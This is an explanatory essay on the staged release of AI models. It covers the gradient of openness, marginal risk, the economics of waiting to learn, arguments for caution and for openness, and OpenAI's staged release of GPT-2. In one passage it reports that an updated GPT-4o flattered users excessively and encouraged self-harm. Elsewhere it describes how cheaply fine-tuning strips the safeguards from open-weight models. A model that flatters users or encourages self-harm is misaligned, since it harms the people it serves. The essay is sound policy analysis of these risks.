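# Staged release of AI models: matching openness to how well the harms are understood

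## What staged release is and the principle behind it

Staged release means releasing a new AI model in steps. The developer either publishes smaller versions before larger ones or gives the model to a small audience before a wide one, and looks for harms between steps. Sometimes the developer never completes the release.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research and head of its Fundamental AI Research centre (FAIR), gave the usual reason for staged release in an interview with The Verge (*Meta’s AI research head wants open source licensing to change*, 30 October 2023). She said that how Meta releases its research or code "depends on the maturity of the work". When the researchers do not know what harm the work could do, or how safe it is, she said, "we're careful about releasing the research to a smaller group". The interview was mainly about Llama 2, the language model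 that Meta had released that July under a licence that critics thought too restrictive to count as open source.

In her second sentence, Pineau ties "maturity" to knowledge of harm, though the word could also mean, for example, how finished a piece of work is. She also gives the smaller group a role, since FAIR wanted a diverse set of researchers to see its work and comment on it. Her view is that a developer should release a result only as widely as the understanding of its harms warrants. It can be called the safety-maturity principle, though this is not an established term. A technical developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) had the same idea and proposed opening a system in layers, with papers and the general design first, then a hosted version to try out, and the model itself last, once people understand its safety better.

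### What a developer can take back

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in requests, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its training data and code may stay private, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source" for most such models. Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, produced the framework together.

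After launch, a developer that hosts its model can monitor for abuse, limit the number of requests, block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and points out that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can fine-tune it (train it further on other data), remove its refusals and pass the result on without the developer knowing.

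Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that sites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take one down, and that this deters many casual wrongdoers. But a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix after the weights are published. A company that runs a model for its users can fix a flaw for all of them at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people install it.

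In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for almost three weeks to comply with United States export controls, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). It could not have cut off access if the weights had been public. Hosted access is still only partly reversible, because a host can stop future use but cannot recall what users have already made with the model. Tse and colleagues also note that customers who fine-tune a hosted model through an API can override its safeguards.

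Not everyone can run a large model, even when its weights are published. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, at an upfront cost of about $200,000 before servers. This barrier gives less protection than it seems to. Tse and colleagues warn that a well-equipped team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which people with far less skill can then download.

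### The gradient of release

Developers have several options between keeping everything private and publishing everything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them in six levels, using systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and some chosen outputs | Gopher (DeepMind) |
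| Gradual or staged | The system in steps, over a period of time | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Inputs and outputs through the developer's interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as training data | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | All components, with documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

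More open releases let outside researchers audit and study more, but leave the developer with less control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a newer version of the scale that makes fine-tuning through an API a separate level, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the example.

Five of the levels describe a state that a system can be in, but the second, staged release, describes a movement between states. Solaiman classified each system by its status on the day it was announced, so GPT-2 appears as staged although anyone can download it today. It is more useful to think of staging as a route along the scale, which may stop at any point.

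A developer also has to choose whether to open a given level of access to the public or gate it, limiting it to selected people. Gates work better on a server than on a download, because a host can revoke a user's account, but a researcher who has received the weights can send them to a colleague. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) nonetheless proposes gated downloads of the most capable models for credentialed researchers only, modeled on medical archives such as the UK Biobank. Solaiman considers such gates unreliable as a technical mechanism but still a barrier to sharing.

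### Two meanings of one term

In 2019 "staged release" meant, fairly specifically, publishing weaker versions of a model before more capable ones. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the weakest, and used the intervals to study misuse with outside partners. Each published version was open to everyone, including its weights, though some selected research organisations had access to the larger versions before the public did.

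Most of the strongest models now stay on their developers' servers, and "staged release" has come to mean, loosely, that a developer starts with a narrow release and uses it to find and fix problems. Usually the developer limits who can use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes staged release as giving a model to progressively larger groups. A developer can also limit the model's functions, for example by launching it for everyone but leaving fine-tuning for later. No agreed definition specifies how small the first group must be, how long the stage must last or how the developer must use it, so a few days of early access for favoured customers could be called a staged release.

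Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September 2026, is a recent example of staging by audience. Google first gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, offered the United States government early access, and said it would gather feedback from testers before a wide release. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukçuoğlu, wrote that frontier capabilities at this level require "a phased approach" (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

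Developers learn different things from staging by size and staging by audience. Staging by size exposes a weak model to the whole public, including people with bad intentions, but the developer still has to guess how the strong model will behave. That guess can be badly wrong. Solaiman cites research on extremist text that found a significantly higher risk in GPT-3 than in its predecessor, GPT-2. Staging by audience tests the strong model directly, but the developer picks the testers, and few of them will be as persistent as a real attacker.

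Open-weight developers can also stage by audience, provided that the weights come last. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, though the account is Z.AI's description of its own product. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 over a shorter period, with hosted access on 16 July 2026 and weights on 27 July, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). An eleven-day gap does not by itself make a staged release in Solaiman's sense. She intends the interval for work that reduces risk, and such work matters only if its results can still change the next step.

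Developers also have reasons besides safety to restrict access. Xataka observes that restriction protects a company's lead over its competitors and keeps outsiders from checking its claims. The published test results for Argon, for example, came from Google itself. Pineau defended the limits on Meta's openness partly on the grounds that sharing more could hurt its business. A small first audience is therefore weak evidence that a developer is following the safety-maturity principle. Better evidence is what the audience was asked to find out and whether the answer affected the release.

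### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email may add little, because free models can already do this. Marginal risk matters most for open weights, where a developer has to judge the risk correctly before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which reports OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models, gives this as the reason for putting more weight on "differential harm" than in earlier releases.

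The best-known procedure for estimating it comes from Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, and Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, summarise its six steps. The analyst

1. specifies the threat;
2. establishes how large the risk already is without open models;
3. establishes which defences already exist;
4. presents evidence of what the release would add;
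5. considers how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
6. states the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and his colleagues checked existing work on the risks of open models against this list and found the evidence insufficient in many cases. This doesn't seem to have improved much. Tse and colleagues write in 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against such baselines.

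The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on when they are released and what they are compared with. Weights that would add a great deal of risk in March may add almost none in September if somebody else has published a comparable model by then. An open-weight model that matches a hosted one in ability still adds some risk, because people can strip its safeguards and nobody can monitor its use. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

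A serious objection to using the measure alone is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of small increases in risk can pass without anyone objecting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these increases may compound into a large total. If each of ten releases raises the probability of some harm by 2 per cent over the level before it, the tenth leaves the probability about 22 per cent higher than at the start. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the accumulated trend from time to time, as well as each model.

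### Knowing a harm and knowing it is small

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. How well these are known is a separate matter. Suppose testers estimate a 4 to 5 per cent chance that one model will enable a serious attack, but for another model can say only that the chance is between 0 and 20 per cent. The second harm is poorly understood and may turn out to be nothing, and a trial with a small group could narrow the range considerably. The same trial would change little for the first model, because the testers already know the probability fairly well, and even a 4 per cent chance is a high risk if the attack is severe enough.

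Pineau's remark, about work whose harm nobody knows yet, covers the second model. She did not say what should happen when the harm becomes known and proves to be large. A well-understood harm can be the best reason to withhold a model, so the principle does not promise that openness grows with understanding. Google worried that hackers would want Argon because it is very good at finding critical flaws in software, and knowing more about that ability was a reason to give fewer people access.

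Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by the size of the risk. The developer publishes the weights in full in the green zone, restricts or stages release in the yellow zone, and suspends release in the red zone. A model may stay in the yellow zone for years even if its dangers are thoroughly documented. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to report how uncertain their risk estimate is. The uncertainty is greater for open weights than for a hosted model, because no one can be sure how long the safeguards will survive further training by strangers.

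When a stage should end also depends on which of the two reasons led to it. A stage meant to answer a question ends once the question is answered, whether or not the answer favours release. If the danger is already known, studying the model further will not end the stage. Something else has to change first: the developer builds better safeguards, defenders fix the flaws that the model can find, or another company publishes an equally capable model, which reduces the marginal risk of releasing this one.

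## When waiting to learn is worth the delay

A developer that restricts a new model at first gives up some benefit now to make a better decision later. Before release, the developer does not know how much harm the model's weights will do, and it cannot take them back once they are published. A period of restricted access can reduce that uncertainty while the developer is still able to publish or withhold the weights.

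In economics, option value is the value of keeping a choice open. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that holding a technology back today preserves the option of halting it tomorrow if bad news arrives before then. But most people go without the model during the delay, and the option is worth little if the tests are unlikely to find the danger or if the weights get out anyway.

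### A two-period illustration

The following calculation shows how these considerations trade off. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of the works cited here. A developer has finished an AI model and looks two periods ahead. It can publish the weights now. Or it can restrict access for the first period, test the model, and publish in the second period unless the tests show that the model is dangerous. Six quantities matter:

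- B, the benefit of open release in each period;
- a, the share of B that people still get under restricted access;
- p, the chance that the model is dangerous;
- d, the chance that testing reveals the danger if there is one;
- H, the one-off harm that a dangerous model does once it is public;
- q, the chance that the weights leak, or that somebody else publishes a comparable model, during the wait.

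Publishing now is worth 2B − pH. Waiting brings aB in the first period. In the second period there is a chance q that the model or its equal is public whatever the tests found, and the result is then B − pH. Otherwise the developer still controls the release. With probability pd the tests have found a real danger, so the developer withholds the model, loses B and avoids H. Subtracting one plan from the other shows that waiting is better when

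(1 − q) · p · d · (H − B) > (1 − a) · B

The left side is the expected gain from stopping a dangerous release, and the right side is the benefit people miss in the first period.

With B = 10, a = 0.4, p = 0.05, d = 0.6, H = 500 and q = 0.2, the left side is 11.76 and the right side is 6, so the developer should wait. If q rises to 0.6, the left side falls to 5.88 and immediate release is slightly better. The same happens if q stays at 0.2 but the tests are half as good (d = 0.3). A developer with weak tests therefore has about as little reason to wait as one that probably cannot keep the model to itself. Both problems are realistic. For example, developers lost exclusive control of their models when other people rebuilt GPT-2 before OpenAI had published the largest version, and when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked soon after Meta had offered them to researchers.

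The calculation assumes that restricted access does no harm, that testing never finds a safe model unsafe, that a leak brings the public the full benefit as well as the full harm, and that a benefit next year is worth as much as one today. It also assumes that H stays the same during the wait. Defenders might use that time to prepare, which would favour waiting.

The inequality also compares only two plans, immediate release and waiting. With the first set of numbers, immediate release has an expected harm of 25 and a benefit of 20 over both periods, so it is worth −5. Waiting is worth 0.76, but keeping the model hosted for both periods is worth 4.2, more than either. Even after a clean test, the model has a 2.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm of publishing it is 10.3, against a benefit of 10. A developer can use the inequality to check whether a restricted stage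 is better than immediate release, but still has to decide afterwards whether to publish at all.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists have built fuller models of the same choice, which differ mainly in where the learning comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may prove disastrous. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. If a disaster comes, the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. The believed probability that a disaster is coming, μ, falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike.

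A planner who cares about all of society should switch a sector over once the extra output from switching today exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the current yearly risk of disaster (μλ), times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the discounted cost of being stuck. As μ falls, and the risk with it, more sectors pass this test, so adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

In the worked example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors could not switch back. By the formula for μ, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

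Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the damage it could do would exceed its output. One reason is that they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology threatens more. The other is that faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of it. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

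These figures are for an economy and don't give a timetable for publishing an AI model. Acemoglu and Lensman also ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. But the rule about being unable to switch back also applies to AI releases, and published weights are the extreme case because the developer can practically never take them back.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harms as time passes, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows how much the conclusions depend on it. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the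 level of adoption, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 10 but does 20 of damage if AI is harmful, and that there is a 52 per cent chance that it is. These numbers are made up, but the rules are Gans's. Adoption loses an average of 0.4 per period, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt. A planner who can learn and later withdraw should adopt fully at once. The expected loss in the first period is still 0.4, but the 48 per cent chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 10 in the second is worth 4.8 if later benefits count in full. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.8 over the two periods. The best first step is then to adopt at a little under half scale, for an expected gain of about 0.7.

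Gans sums up the effect of learning on first-period adoption, compared with a world in which the planner cannot learn at all:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only from use | Faster | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; faster, or unchanged, if the planner expects a net loss |
| Learning in the lab | No change | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; no change if the planner expects a net loss |

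Published weights belong in the right-hand column and hosted access mostly in the left. For harms that show only in use, this suggests opening a hosted version widely, learning from it while the developer can still change it, and publishing the weights afterwards. Gans does not discuss weights, but he gives policymakers similar advice in a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024). He recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, to find harms while the damage can still be limited.

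Real developers learn both by scaling a technology up and by letting time pass at a given scale, and Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two in one model. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. For example, a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a technology for long enough, so a long trial with a few people or a short trial with many would miss it. New information can also change what an earlier result meant.

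Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that would protect society even if the regulator knows little about what the firm can learn or what it wants. They propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale up by a given date, which the regulator adjusts as news comes in. The firm may go slower, and sometimes will, because it also values the option of stopping. They prove that letting it do so never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had set the pace itself. The cap is also the only such rule that a regulator would never later want to replace. A regulator might want to replace a fixed six-month wait, for example, because a discovery in the second month may make the remaining four pointless or far too few.

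None of the three models includes a leak or a rival, which q represents in the illustration, so they allow more time for waiting than AI companies have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that is about right, a frontier developer that plans to wait two years should expect somebody else to publish a comparable model first.

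### The case for caution

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest early case for holding some models back. They accept that openness has served ordinary software well. When anyone can read a program's code, defenders can find and fix its flaws, and this usually helps them more than it helps attackers. They expect the balance to tip towards attackers as AI models become more capable, because attackers can remove a model's safeguards and nobody has to install fixes. Finding a model's flaws also takes researchers a lot of time and money, and often there is no simple remedy.

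In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that existing models had arguably not reached the most extreme risks, such as real help with biological weapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure. They argued that some coming models would be too risky to open "at least initially", but might become safe to open later, as society grew more resilient and safety methods improved. Here the danger itself shrinks over time, which the two-period illustration leaves out. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this effect to their model by letting a harmful technology become safe at some rate, and they find that an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule.

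OpenAI (2024) made a similar point in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Department of Commerce agency that was studying open weights. OpenAI compared early access for defenders to the custom among security researchers of keeping a new software flaw quiet until others have had time to patch it. If an AI model can attack computer systems, the operators of power grids and hospitals could use it first to strengthen their own systems. The delay is then useful even if the developer learns nothing new about the model.

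The same case for caution also points to a weakness in staging. Under hosted access, a developer tests the model with its safeguards on, and Seger and colleagues warn that good results may not hold once the weights are public. In the terms of the illustration, d is lower than it looks unless the testers also attack the weights, as outsiders will after release.

Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have needed only several hundred steps of further training to undo the safeguards on the most tamper-resistant models. An attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release, in which testers train the model further to see how dangerous it could become. Without such a test, a restricted stage leaves the main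 question about open weights unanswered, however long it lasts.

### The case for openness

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their colleagues, whose procedure for estimating marginal risk was described earlier, object to how critics of open weights count the harm. By their reasoning, H in the illustration should include only the marginal harm, which is the harm that existing models and tools don't already allow. If they already allow half of the 500, H falls to 250, the left side drops to 5.76, and immediate release becomes narrowly the better choice. The public faces the same danger as before, but withholding this model prevents less of it. Developers have since made such comparisons themselves, as with the open-weight model Inkling.

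In July 2024, an NTIA report recommended that the US government not restrict the open-weight models then available, because the evidence did not justify it. The report also recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the models' risks and be ready to act if those risks grew. Under this approach, the models stay open while the government waits to learn more. This works well as long as each new model adds only a little risk, but if one adds a great deal, the government will learn of it after the weights have been released.

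AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in an online magazine, goes further and argues against keeping open models behind the best closed ones. It argues that a restriction needs evidence above a minimum level of confidence, because risk depends on probability, severity and how certain the estimates are. Experts disagreed widely about loss of control and about the effect of AI on cyberattacks. Meanwhile, others can help stop misuse, such as banks that block payments and laboratories that screen orders for dangerous materials.

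The commentary describes several drawbacks of waiting, which the illustration reduces to a single number, a. Under hosted access, a hospital cannot inspect the model, keep its patients' data entirely away from the developer, or adapt the model as freely. By mid-2025, developers had shared over 140,000 adaptations of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. If few of these uses remain possible under hosted access, a is low and the right side of the inequality is large. Relying on a handful of firms for an essential technology is another drawback, which grows the longer the restriction lasts.

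The commentary's August 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" is now dated, since a year later Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon because of what it could do for hackers. The demand for confident evidence is a strong objection to a permanent ban that rests on speculation, but a weaker objection to a few months of testing, because testing can remedy low confidence. A developer that was already sure p was zero or one would have nothing to learn from a test.

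The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept a rule that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes, and document their decision. Seger and colleagues want rigorous risk assessments and list staged release among the alternatives to immediate openness. They differ over inconclusive evaluations, after which the commentary would let the developer publish and Seger and colleagues would have it hold back. The illustration cannot settle this because the answer depends on p and H, which the two sides dispute.

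### Harms that appear only in wide use

The strongest objection to a small first stage is that it may miss harms that appear only in wider use. In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI repeated its view from 2023 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Despite long testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. OpenAI therefore favours what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from how people use them. If OpenAI is right, d in the illustration is low under restricted access, so waiting has little benefit.

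Gans points out that laboratory tests can reveal a system's direct effects but not the effects that arise when many people change their behaviour in response. A new social network algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have broad effects on how people behave once everyone uses it. A short trial can also make a system look worse than it is. Generative AI might at first demotivate students by making assessment harder, then over the years give them new and more personal ways of learning, which a one-term trial would miss.

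*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) offers a way to think about how large a first group of users has to be. In its model, the chance of learning something from a test is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users, κ is the number needed to be certain of learning, and α is a number below one. If α is a half and κ is a million, a test with 10,000 users has a 10 per cent chance of producing information, and one with 250,000 users has a 50 per cent chance. For some harms a handful of experts is enough, so α is close to zero. For others κ may be the entire population, so only full release is sure to reveal the harm. The model also allows short-run harm to differ from long-run harm, so even a large test may mislead.

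But wide use does not require open weights. OpenAI's experience, described in the same comment, is the best reply to the objection. It kept GPT-3 and its successors on its own servers, and so learned how people misused them. Working with Microsoft, it detected state-backed hackers who were using its models to help with cyberattacks, and disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI sells hosted access, so this conclusion suits its business, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that, because no developer can watch people use a downloaded copy.

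In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted for the public. According to Casper and colleagues, outside evaluations after the release found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's tests had not stopped the update, so the objection about labs was right here. But OpenAI then went back to the earlier version, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. This case belongs in the left-hand column of Gans's table, where learning from use favours faster adoption because the developer can reverse it.

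Hosted access cannot show a developer everything about a later open release. People who rent a model cannot modify it as freely as people who own a copy, and the developer learns little about how altered copies would spread. As a partial remedy, Casper and colleagues suggest letting users fine-tune a hosted model before the developer publishes the weights, usually with no restrictions on the training data, so that the developer sees realistic misuse. The developer learns more this way but also accepts more risk. The more realistic the test, the harder it is to assume, as the illustration does, that restricted access does no harm.

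### Who decides when understanding is mature enough

The developer bears only some of the costs and benefits, though the argument so far has treated it as bearing all of them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms count only part of the damage a disaster would do to society, so they adopt the new technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong places first, because a use that is disastrous for the public can be harmless or profitable for the firm.

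Guerreiro and colleagues find the same bias in testing. It arises because the developer ignores most of the harm to others and is more optimistic than society about how large the harm will be. When uncertainty is high, the developer still tests, but on more people than society would choose, and it then releases some systems that society would withdraw. So even a developer that sincerely believes in waiting to learn can release a system too soon.

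Making developers pay for the harm they cause works in this model if everyone agrees about the risks. It fails if the developer is too optimistic, because the developer then expects to pay little. A tax in advance could correct for the optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. A developer that had to report its beliefs would pretend to be more worried than it was, to lower the tax. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) makes the general point that those best placed to learn about a technology's harms, such as private labs, often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report truthfully.

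Guerreiro and colleagues propose a solution that does not require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first either permits release or requires a test on a limited group, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. More than 50 financial regulators run roughly similar trials, following the British one, which started in 2015. The proposal depends on the regulator judging the risks well and being able to reverse the first release. With an open-weight model, the first release can be reversed only if the test runs on the developer's servers, so the regulator has to intervene before the weights are published.

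Not everyone would give a regulator this power. Under the policy OpenAI described to the NTIA, the company rates its own models and does not deploy one it rates as high risk until safeguards have reduced the risk. Seger and colleagues want developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on release standards, and governments to enforce them when the stakes are high enough. The documented decision that AI Frontiers would accept leaves the final choice to the developer but lets outsiders see its reasons. They could judge those reasons better if the developer had also written down, before the restricted stage began, which findings would make it withhold the model.

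## GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI set no such test in advance for GPT-2, a text generator it released in four sizes during 2019. But it explained each step publicly, so readers can compare its reasons with what its partners and people working independently were finding at the time.

### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, showed the largest version continuing a prompt in coherent prose for a page or more. The model made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned underwater, and a good sample usually took a few tries. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable.

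The four versions differ in their number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Date (2019) | Version published | Versions still held back |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| May | 355 million | 774 million and 1.5 billion, shared with partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | 1.5 billion, shared with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | None |

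OpenAI first reported that the three smaller models had 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It later revised these figures, so accounts from early 2019 use the old ones.

In February, OpenAI held back the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It also withheld the training data and training code. It said it would discuss its strategy again in six months, but did not promise to release larger versions.

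OpenAI announced its plan to release the whole family in stages when it released the second model in May. It thought this version carried more risk of misuse than the smallest but substantially less than the largest. It also believed many others could already train something as capable, and said this "evolving replication landscape" had informed its decision. It listed several other factors, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size and the demand for good uses, and admitted it was still unsure about some of them.

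By August, OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use. It had found useful applications, such as tools that complete a programmer's code or correct grammar, and according to MIT Technology Review it concluded that releasing the third version would do more good than harm. OpenAI released the full model and its code on 5 November, Synced (2019) reported. OpenAI said it was publishing the weights to help people detect GPT-2's output. It acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but it wanted to give future developers an example of a completed staged release.

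### What the partners studied

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research. In August, it named four academic partners and said their results would inform its decision on whether to release the full model. It also published its legal agreement for such sharing, which allowed only non-commercial use, so that other organisations could reuse the text.

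Each partner had a separate question:

- Cornell University studied how easily language models' disinformation takes people in.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in GPT-2.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's output after someone has fine-tuned the model on a specialised subject.

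In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples from each of the four models under each of two sampling settings, so anyone, including researchers without an agreement, could study the output of the withheld versions.

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and real ones from the New York Times. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged the synthetic articles credible, against 83 per cent for the real ones. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person had generated the samples and periodically chosen some to show. The result therefore applies to GPT-2 with a human editor, and the unedited model might have done worse. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that this survey and research on another model, Grover, made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

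In Cornell's later survey, people rated the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 out of 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the gain in average score fell from 0.65 to 0.19. OpenAI wrote that the small final gain made it "more inclined to release" the full model.

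This is an early form of marginal risk, since OpenAI was comparing the full model with one that anybody could already download. However, the larger jump in credibility came with the August release, and OpenAI didn't publish the scores until November. Its announcement also gives no score for human-written articles, which would show whether 6.91 is close to the ceiling. Scoring single passages also leaves out much of what OpenAI had feared in February, such as how much text one person could now produce.

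CTEC researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the resulting models produced synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on this text, though CTEC found they could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was generating it.

OpenAI's November announcement has no results from Oregon or Texas, so two of the four partnerships produced findings that OpenAI cited when it made its last decision. OpenAI did the main detection work itself. It also did the bias work that the announcement describes, a set of probes for gender, race and religion that it called incomplete.

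### Detection, and the search for misuse

In August, OpenAI said that a detector of AI-written text would probably have to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time to be useful in practice. Existing detectors reached only the low to middle nineties, and they did worse on text from fine-tuned models.

The standard looks extreme until one counts the false alarms. Suppose that a website receives a million articles, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and that its detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the synthetic articles but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so five out of six flags are wrong. At 99.9 per cent, it flags 9,990 synthetic articles and 990 human ones. (The website is invented; only the accuracy levels come from OpenAI.)

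For the November release, OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. It caught about 95 per cent of the synthetic text. OpenAI did not consider this accurate enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgment and metadata (information about a text other than its words). It still published the detector, knowing that people could also use it to practise evading detection.

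In the same work, OpenAI found that text from larger models is harder to recognise, but that detectors trained on it are more accurate and robust. This was an argument for releasing the full model, because defenders could then generate as much training material as they liked. The samples OpenAI published in May had already provided some of this material.

OpenAI looked for actual misuse of GPT-2 and found people discussing how it might help with spam and phishing, but found no code or instructions for doing so and no case of anyone doing it. The Verge reported the finding, "no strong evidence of misuse so far", in an article titled *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

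How much this shows depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Nobody could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, so a careful propagandist could have used the public versions for months without anyone knowing. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. Looking for discussion and shared tools was sensible, and would probably have revealed widespread use by spammers, who tend to trade methods, but it was much less likely to reveal use by a government. Before November, the evidence also came only from the smaller versions, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

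### The replications

By August, OpenAI had spoken with "more than five groups" that had replicated GPT-2. The newsletter The Batch, in *How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019), put the number at five and noted that some had also chosen a staged release. As far as OpenAI knew, none had yet published a full-size model.

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close to doing so in June. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes how he trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters in about a week on specialised chips that Google lent him free of charge. He spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.
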